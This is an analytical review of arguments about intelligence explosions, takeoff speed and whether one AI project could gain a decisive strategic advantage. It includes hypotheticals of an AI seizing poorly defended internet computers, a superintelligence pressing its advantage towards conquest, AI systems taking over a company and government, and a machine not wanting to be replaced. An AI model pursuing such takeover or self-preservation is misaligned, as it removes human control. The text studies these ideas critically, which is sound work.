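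The roboticist Hans Moravec published similar equations in 1999. Ord notes that Moravec too let AI labour speed up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In his equations, computing speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge, and faster computers add to that stock more quickly, so both become infinite at a finite date.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a different curve in 2001. In his model, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which alone would give ordinary exponential growth, but the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. For example, if computing power doubles every two years at first and its growth rate doubles each decade, it will double about 7 times in the first decade, 14 in the second and 29 in the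 third. Computing power still remains finite at every date. This difference matters less than it may seem for how soon machines would far surpass humans, since physical limits would end either kind of growth at some finite level.

### One mind or many

None of these equations has a term for the number of minds, but most of the people who proposed them had views about it, and Good's were the most definite. In his 1962 essay, he expected machines to exchange information so much faster than a human committee that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

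This is an early form of the claim that a singularity would unify the world, but Good's "presumably" shows that he mostly assumed it. He gave no reason why machines built by rival governments to serve rival aims would merge rather than compete. Fast communication would make merging possible, but it would also help each machine coordinate its own side's forces.

In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff gave a different reason to favour large machines. He suggested that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would raise its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words. If so, one huge machine would produce more science than many small ones of the same total size. Whoever owned the largest machine would have an advantage, but two countries could still each own a huge one.

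Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent themselves
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

The network route leads most naturally to a single mind with millions of people and machines as its parts. Improving human brains or linking them more closely to computers would instead produce many superhuman individuals. Vinge thought that amplifying humans would probably be much easier than building an artificial mind, because in humans the hardest problems of development are already solved. He also suggested that a strongly superhuman intelligence might itself be a society of very capable smaller minds. He expected rivalry between states and companies to continue until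 the singularity, since any government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else reached it first.

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* combined the human and machine routes. He expected tiny devices in the brain to connect people to computers, until the artificial part of their thinking far exceeded the biological part. This process would start with billions of separate people, but Kurzweil also thought that machine minds could join and separate at will, so their number might not be fixed.

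These writers said little about whether a singularity would produce a resource-based civilisation. I. J. Good thought that suitably motivated machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. Solomonoff thought they would be invaluable in administering very large projects, including providing food and shelter for billions of people. Neither argued that the machines would do this without prices. Solomonoff did notice a problem for planners who rely on forecasts of people's behaviour. Once a forecast is public, people may change their behaviour and make it false. In other cases, several forecasts could each come true if announced, and someone would have to choose between them on ethical grounds.

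### Chalmers's three premises

Philosophers largely ignored the subject until David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, and he qualified each with the words "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way:

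1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion, with the same qualification, is that AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but he didn't build it into the argument. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still expect AI to take several decades to get from human level to superintelligence.

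He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Copying a human brain does not, since a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original. But a fast-running copy of a good researcher might help find an extendible method.

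The third premise is Good's loop, and Chalmers stated the assumption that Good had left out. This assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 steps, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first.

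Proportionality determines the size of the steps but not how long they take. Forty-nine steps would take 98 years at two years each, but less than two years at two weeks each. To fill this gap, Chalmers added the premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. But faster hardware shortens only the thinking part of each step, so it doesn't remove a three-month wait for new chips.

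Many people doubt that "10 per cent more intelligent" means anything, so Chalmers gave a second version of the argument that does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can write still better programmers, and enough programming skill brings scientific skill with it, both will explode. The link may be weak for some abilities, and Chalmers pointed out that it is easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

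### What might stop the process

Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters" excludes a lot, because he defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a nanotechnology accident could destroy the industry needed to build them. Energy or money could run out, as resources do in most natural feedback loops. People might decide not to build such machines, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also refuse to create successors, perhaps because they judged it to be against their interests. Good had noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to be replaced, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead.

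Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, either a lack of will or a deliberate ban. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent such research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machine first. He also saw that the number of powerful machines could affect the pace. If the first AI+ were strongly disposed to create something greater, an explosion might be inevitable. If an AI+ with that disposition came later, other machines might already be able to restrain it.

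He treated diminishing returns separately, as an obstacle inside the loop. If successive gains fell from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, the proportionality thesis would be false, and an explosion might never happen even in a world at peace with unlimited money. He called this perhaps the most serious structural problem, but his reply was brief. He argued that small differences in people's design ability seem to make a large difference to what they design, and he contrasted Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

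### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad found that reply far too weak. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he objected that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, so the example does not show that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. These criticisms succeed, because a defender of the thesis has to justify extrapolating dozens of generations ahead from one early success.

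Thorstad also warned against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad argued against the strong claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He calculated that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and considered this too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. But it would be fast enough for Chalmers, who required only superintelligence within decades. Thorstad's objections therefore count more against a takeoff lasting months than against one lasting twenty years.

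He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Employing machines as researchers doesn't make the remaining problems any easier.

The best reply is that, although ideas get harder to find, each discovery in AI research can also enlarge the workforce. Suppose an improvement doubles the amount of research that machines can do. If the next improvement is twice as hard, it takes the same time as the last, and growth is exponential. If it is one and a half times as hard, it takes three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it is three times as hard, progress slows down. Ord shows how economic models of research can include both effects, so that explosive growth remains possible despite diminishing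 returns. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on which effect is larger, which only measurement can establish.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is partly arithmetic. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as they were, the process becomes only ten times faster. Machines may write software in seconds, but mining, building power stations and equipping chip factories will take much longer.

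Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a related problem in which a researcher has to test ideas one at a time. Intelligence helps the researcher pick a promising idea but doesn't shorten the test. A researcher who always picks the best idea is therefore at most ten times as fast as one who picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. With slow physical tests, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 with quick digital tests.

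Defenders can answer that a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into ten years. They can also dispute the assumption that the slow part stays the same, since a clever researcher may find a quicker test, run a thousand tests at once or replace some of them with a simulation. Luuk's simulation excludes such improvements by design. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital. So the objection is stronger against predictions of new factories within weeks than against predictions of rapid improvement in algorithms.

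Physical limits are harder to dispute. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly risks overheating, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Solomonoff, Chalmers and Ord all accept that such limits rule out an actual infinity. The size of an explosion depends on how far the limits lie above the human level. Chalmers argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence, and that foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of machines. Better algorithms can also get more from the same chips. But growth might still slow before it reached the limits.

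Thorstad also doubted that intelligence has kept pace with computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cited research finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

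That evidence depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go players receive Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that arguments for an explosion have the same problem, since one that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. A better test is how much useful research a machine can do, because that research drives the next round of improvement.

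A very intelligent machine might still lack power. Thorstad asks why we should think a machine has almost godlike abilities because it scores several orders of magnitude above an average human, and he thinks believers should explain how it would get from intelligence to control. Chalmers's best answer is that a machine that is good at design but poor at science, diplomacy or war might be able to design another machine that is good at them. That would give machines more skills, but they would still need factories, money, weapons or willing people to put those skills to use.

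Bostrom's case for a singleton, or single world order, relied on one project gaining a lead that no rival could close. Thorstad argues that if superintelligence emerges more slowly, rivals have more time to compete for power and everyone else has more time to react. Slower growth would therefore make a singleton less likely to arise this way, though states could still create one by treaty.

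## Could one project pull ahead of the world? The arguments of 2006 to 2014

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, published in a journal in 2006, is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, by one route or another. He thought this more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no deadline, so it could be true even if AI never took off.

### Why the world might unite at all

Bostrom's historical evidence is that political units have grown, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it ends with a single unit. But the newest units have much less power over their members than nation states do. A nation state can tax its provinces and stop them fighting each other, while the United Nations can't reliably do either with its members. Empires have also broken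 up into separate states, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

His other reason is that some problems may have no solution while several independent powers exist. In an arms race, every state might be better off if all of them disarmed, but none can safely go first. He also worried that space colonists might burn up most of the available resources in a race to claim them, and that evolutionary competition could favour ways of life nobody would choose. A singleton could solve such problems by enforcing an agreement on everyone. Support for one might grow if the problems became more pressing, or after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were created in response to world wars. Still, the usefulness of a singleton is weak evidence that one will form. States have lived with the danger of nuclear war for about eighty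 years without creating a world government.

An elected world parliament could unify the world, and so could a moral code that spread by itself. Followers of such a code might favour one another in every deal. Once there were enough of them and they could spot cheats, anyone who stayed outside would be worse off, and the code could become universal without a central government.

The main danger of a singleton is that its failure would ruin the whole civilisation, whereas when a single state fails, its people can emigrate and its neighbours survive. With good enough surveillance or mind control, a bad singleton might also last forever. Bostrom expected some inventions, such as reliable lie detectors, to make a singleton easier to form, and others, such as cryptography, to make centralised control harder.

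He also thought that a breakthrough in AI could produce a singleton, since whoever made the breakthrough could use their lead to stop others from catching up. He did not try to show that anyone could get that far ahead, which two other people debated at length in 2008.

### A few insights or thousands of them

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote their arguments as posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The two men used "foom", a sound effect, to describe an AI that improves itself very quickly.

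Yudkowsky made the case for a fast takeoff in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). People have used roughly unchanged brains to improve technology, which has produced roughly exponential growth. An AI that rewrote its own ways of thinking would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He argued that this loop should either stall or accelerate rapidly, because growth would stay smooth and slow enough for people to follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

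He also expected an AI to improve in jumps. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting computers or taking over badly defended ones on the internet. Even if this only makes it improve itself ten times as fast, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on all the new machines. A bigger jump would come when the AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Yudkowsky doubted that many lesser minds could keep up with one greater mind, since four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, even though a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's.

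A reader called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could call a moderate takeoff unlikely after saying that no mathematics could predict a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can work out how narrow a range of paths would bring an asteroid into the Earth without knowing which path it will take. But the range of conditions that would produce a moderate takeoff is wider than he suggested, since growth stays close to exponential for a while whenever r is near 1, and a small enough k spreads any path over decades. He needed evidence about the values of r and k, and his argument that growth would either fizzle or race away doesn't provide it.

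Hanson doubted that a small group could get very far alone. He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and emerges when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

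The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build rapidly improving tools for thinking. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. They used their own inventions every day and were years ahead of nearly everyone, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson wrote that, besides big ideas, tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use them. He didn't blame any single missing insight, and doubted that a trip to the future to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much.

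Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. This is a good answer to the Engelbart example. Engelbart's software helped people write and share documents, but people still had to do the thinking, so the slowest part of the loop got no faster. His failure is better evidence about machines that assist researchers than about machines that replace them. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer the point about the thousands of small insights. An AI might need them too, and it would have to produce them all itself or get them from others.

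Hanson also listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the others. The gap widens if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if competitors buy parts from each other, share technical standards or leak information. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but the pioneers of farming and industry never came close to that, which Hanson attributed mainly to leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list, so their remaining disagreement was about AI itself, and whether a few design choices could matter so much. Katja Grace's reading-group note *Superintelligence 7* (2014) quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years of AI research he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

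### Fast growth for everyone

People sometimes remember Hanson as the one who expected a slow change. A later essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes his AI revolution as a gradual affair in which people improve technologies over decades or centuries. That is how he thought improvements arrive, but he expected the resulting growth to be extremely fast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into eras of steady growth:

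| Era | Time to double | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |

The first figure is for population and the last is for world output. Each change of era took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If another change followed the same pattern, the world economy would start doubling every three months (15 years divided by 60) or every three weeks (15 years divided by 250). Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is a little faster than his ratios imply.

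Hanson looked for something that could cause such a jump and settled on labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a better mine or power station can't do much for the whole economy, but a machine that does most mental work can. Factories could make such workers far faster than families and schools can raise them. He expected the first ones to be software copies of human brains. Unlike the machines in I. J. Good's argument, they wouldn't need to get any cleverer for growth to take off.

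He expected everybody to share in the growth because the more parts a system has, the less any one of them matters. Doubling the speed of a computer's processor, for example, barely helps someone who is typing a letter. The world economy has the most parts of all, and between 1950 and 2003 no single invention had a visible effect on the figures for world output. A project with one brilliant component would still depend on other people for thousands of ordinary ones, and would usually do better to sell its invention than to hide it.

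Hanson's evidence is thin, since it covers two changes of era and the earliest numbers rest on guesses about prehistoric populations. "Shared" is also a generous description, because farmers displaced most of the world's hunters and the industrial countries conquered a large part of the rest of the world. But nobody ended up ruling the world after either change, which is what matters for a singleton. The best counterexample is the one Yudkowsky kept returning to, the human takeover from other apes, which couldn't buy, copy or steal what made humans successful.

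### Yudkowsky's 2013 paper

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to define more precisely what the two sides disagreed about in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The central quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a machine gains by working on its own intelligence.

In *Hard Takeoff* he had compared the process to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. An AI in which each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements would at first look much like one in which each leads to 1.1. In the first AI, one improvement produces ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. In the second, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing.

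Yudkowsky wanted each side to draw its curve of returns and say which facts from the past would prove it wrong. He suggested several places to look, including human evolution and the progress of chess programs. The growth of our ancestors' brains suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more worth having, probably because the wiring was improving, so selection kept favouring larger brains. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, it doesn't show how much cleverer a brain gets when it doubles in size.

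During the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar observed that a person who spends steadily more time on chess seems to rise steadily in the rankings, while a program that searches through moves needs exponentially more computing to rise as far. Yudkowsky explained that the person learns the patterns of the game, while the program searches through positions. If so, the return depends on the method of thinking, and neither pattern necessarily applies to a machine that does AI research.

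The paper left many of its questions unanswered. Even a precise estimate of returns would not answer Hanson's objection, because high returns could go to everyone. If a thousand firms sell one another improvements, and each improvement leads to 1.1 more somewhere among them, growth explodes across the whole economy rather than within any single firm.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two subjects together, first the speed of takeoff and then the lead it might give. As *Superintelligence 6* sets out, he started from one equation:

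rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If it doubles, the same effort produces half the progress. The equation is true by definition, so any prediction of how fast progress will be depends on how the two quantities change.

Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that the effort equals its capability, A. If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes the growth law with r = 1, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever capability doubles, the increases in effort and recalcitrance cancel, and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves whenever capability doubles, r is 2 and capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

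Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, could be low around the human level. The owners could buy more hardware, an AI that had just learnt to read properly could absorb whole libraries within weeks, or a single missing idea might have been blocking progress. The effort going into improving the system would also rise, at first because success attracts money and researchers. Later the system would reach what he called the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does.

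In one of his illustrations, outsiders work at a constant rate and recalcitrance falls as capability rises, so capability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI's own effort matches theirs, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capability in the equation becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. He offered this only as an example. He concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was more likely than a slow one lasting decades, though he didn't rule out a slow one.

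Grace wasn't convinced. She pointed out in her notes that developers use up things like hardware and reading matter on the way to human level, and asked why a machine that can read at enormous speed wouldn't already have read the internet. She has turned out to be right about this, since language models had taken in a large part of the internet while they were still making elementary mistakes. The missing idea is possible, but people could say the same of any technology, and it rarely happens on a large scale.

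The crossover may also be further off than it seems. In Grace's example, if Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spent half a per cent of their working time searching, their work would speed up by only 0.05 per cent. A company gets a strong feedback loop only when its product does most of what its own employees do. More effort isn't enough to reach the crossover either, since many projects attract a rush of money without coming near the capacity of the rest of the world.

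### What a six-month lead is worth

Whether a fast takeoff produces one winner depends on how far apart the competitors are when it starts. Bostrom found that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will be taking off at the same time. With a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

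The arithmetic is simple if two projects follow the same path, one of them six months behind the other, and neither learns anything from its rival:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| year | ½ | 1.4 times |
| six months | 1 | 2 times |
| three months | 2 | 4 times |
| month | 6 | 64 times |
| week | 26 | about 67 million times |

The same half-year lead is a modest advantage in the second row and an enormous one in the last. More generally, *The polarity problem draft* compares the time the first powerful AI takes to gain power with the lag before the next one appears.

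These ratios stay constant only while growth is exponential. If growth is faster than exponential, they rise. On the path from Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, where speed after t years is 4/(4 − t), a leader six months ahead is twice as fast as its rival after 3.5 years and 51 times as fast after 3.99 years. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio shrinks towards 1. If there is a ceiling, the follower reaches it six months after the leader, so a leader that is 67 million times ahead has only about half a year to use its advantage.

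Thorstad's objection that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control applies here too, and the table leaves out everything the follower might do about being behind.

### Copying, alliances and divided winners

The easiest way to catch up is to copy. Suppose spies bring the follower everything the leader knew a month ago. With monthly doubling, the leader's advantage falls from 64 times to 2. With weekly doubling, it falls from 67 million times to about 20, so the same spying leaves the follower much further behind when progress is faster. The follower must also be able to use what its spies steal. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer to build a bomb, because it needed reactors and uranium as well as drawings. Software is easier to copy than a bomb, but a thief with a stolen AI still needs enough computers to run it.

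Bostrom thought that a follower who fell too far behind might not understand what the leader was doing, and that the leader might be able to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. Grace asked whether a leader would want to keep its technology to itself at all. Most inventions are worth more the more people use them, and she suggested that the inventor of writing should probably not have saved it for a private bid for power, although it must have seemed well suited to one.

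Rivals can also combine. If everyone else is six months behind and their capabilities add up, a leader whose capabilities double every six months can match them all only if it started with at least a third of the world's capacity. With monthly doubling it needs about 1.5 per cent, and with weekly doubling about one part in 67 million. So an alliance is a serious obstacle to a moderately fast leader but hardly hinders a very fast one.

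Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed an alternative view to Grace's notes, thought the very fast case was unlikely because new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime alliance, and large groups overtake small ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. That would take a lead of more than 13 months if its productivity doubled every month, or about three months if it doubled every week.

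A reader of the notes objected that the team would need to beat only the world's armies, not its whole economy, and that it could steal. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces, and that governments were more likely to seize the assets of a firm that had grown too rich than the firm was to steal from others. His reply is persuasive for a company with data centres on some government's territory, but less persuasive if the jump comes as a surprise, which he admitted was the case that mattered.

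Alliances sometimes form with the stronger side rather than against it. Other readers brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated states of millions. Disease happened to help the Spanish, and many local people joined them, hoping to do better under new rulers. An AI project with a lead might similarly find allies by offering part of its advantage to one side of an existing quarrel.

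The leading project may also be divided internally. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but Grace doubted that any small group of Americans could have used them to take over the world. A human project has owners, employees and a government above it, and any of them can refuse, defect or leak secrets. Bostrom thought that an AI might avoid these problems because its parts need not have interests of their own. Without such interests, a rival could not bribe them as it might bribe unhappy employees.

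That holds for an AI that acts as one agent with one goal. Grace noted that an AI could outproduce all of humanity and still not be a single power, because different customers would be running the copies. Two identical programs will compete if each has instructions to enrich its own owner.

Finally, a project with a decisive strategic advantage may decide not to use it. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years but didn't attack the Soviet Union. In the Baruch Plan, it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because communist states were a minority at the United Nations. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to press its advantage. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, but an AI that was indifferent to risk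 and had no moral rules against conquest might. However, an AI's tolerance for risk depends on how people build it, not on how fast AI advances.

### Kokotajlo's slower route

Much of this suggests that no single project would take over the world without a very fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

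He first pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had steamships with iron hulls. He thought that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. The Germany of 1939, for example, would probably have defeated everyone in 1910. If history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those thirty years, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

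Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought that an AI project could keep one by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones, so it wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Britain failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but a single company leaks less than a whole economy, and an AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Investors or a government could fund it in the meantime. He also thought that rivals would find it hard to pool their research, and that an alliance that did so successfully would just be another project that might win.

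That last reply concedes a lot, because if the winning "project" includes most of the world's governments, the result looks more like a singleton created by treaty than a company's private victory.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more basic mistake, confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, mainly because of public discoveries, the others produce 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader's 300 secrets put it less than four months ahead. The lead it needs has also shrunk, from thirty years to three, so it still has only a tenth of what it needs.

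The same correction applies to the six-month lead. With monthly doubling, the leader was 64 times as capable because each project made all its progress alone, so the follower stayed six months behind however fast they went. If the doubling time falls from six months to one because of discoveries that everyone shares, the lag can also shrink to one month, and the leader is still only twice as capable. The leader pulls away only if much of the acceleration comes from its own work and doesn't spread to other projects, which is close to what Hanson had said in 2008.

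Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong, but he didn't entirely give up its conclusion. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that a single corporation could probably pull ahead if it did 30 per cent of the research that mattered at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

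Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. The company would then control the country's army and economy without having to outgrow either.

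## The case for a gradual takeoff, 2017 to 2023

Christiano's doubts about a single runaway project came from his broader view of the takeoff, which he set out in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected annual economic growth to pass through 30 per cent on its way from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent, because weaker AI would transform the economy first. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that already had plenty of very capable ones. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, growth would skip the 30 per cent stage, and whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

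### A test for "slow"

Christiano turned this view into a test that uses only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise it is fast.

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and Hanson's figure for the industrial era was 15 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be almost four times as fast as any growth the world economy has had so far.

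Estimates of past world output also suggest that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than any economic change in the past five thousand years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched these estimates for any doubling that was more than four times as fast as every earlier one, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. The figures for prehistoric output are mostly guesswork.

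A slow takeoff could still surprise nearly everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI workers that can replace human ones perfectly and whose total output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 1, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
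| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Year 5 is the first year in which output doubles. Output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. In year 1 the machines add only about two percentage points to growth, which a statistician could mistake for normal variation, but by year 5 they produce three times as much as all the world's people.

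### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but not that its effect would be nearly as large.

His counterexamples are cases where having almost everything needed achieved far less than having all of it. AlphaGo added only a few new ideas to existing methods, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

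Yudkowsky also thought that obstacles outside the laboratory would hide progress. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because trials and approvals take up nearly all the time. He expected such delays to hold economic growth at about 5 per cent a year until an AI was capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy. He thought that AI would then kill everyone, so economic statistics would never show a year of 3,000 per cent growth.

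Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, so their ability to build technology could change suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, he argued, aim directly at usefulness and would improve and sell the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, and that AI developers might come across a similar change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

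Yudkowsky's examples show that a near-miss can be almost worthless, but not how often this happens. Events have favoured Christiano on one point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that already help to find better algorithms, although they can't yet keep AI progress accelerating without more people and computers. But the four-year doubling has not happened, and it never will if Yudkowsky is right.

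A takeoff could also count as slow under this test and still end with one power in charge, which matters for the claim about unity. A government or company could gain control of other countries' armies or computer networks while world output grew at its usual rate.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, tried to find out how often technologies advance in sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a machine's record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new design reaches 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

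The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 separate events. Only ten events caused jumps that were both larger than a century and clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The researchers had deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so such jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

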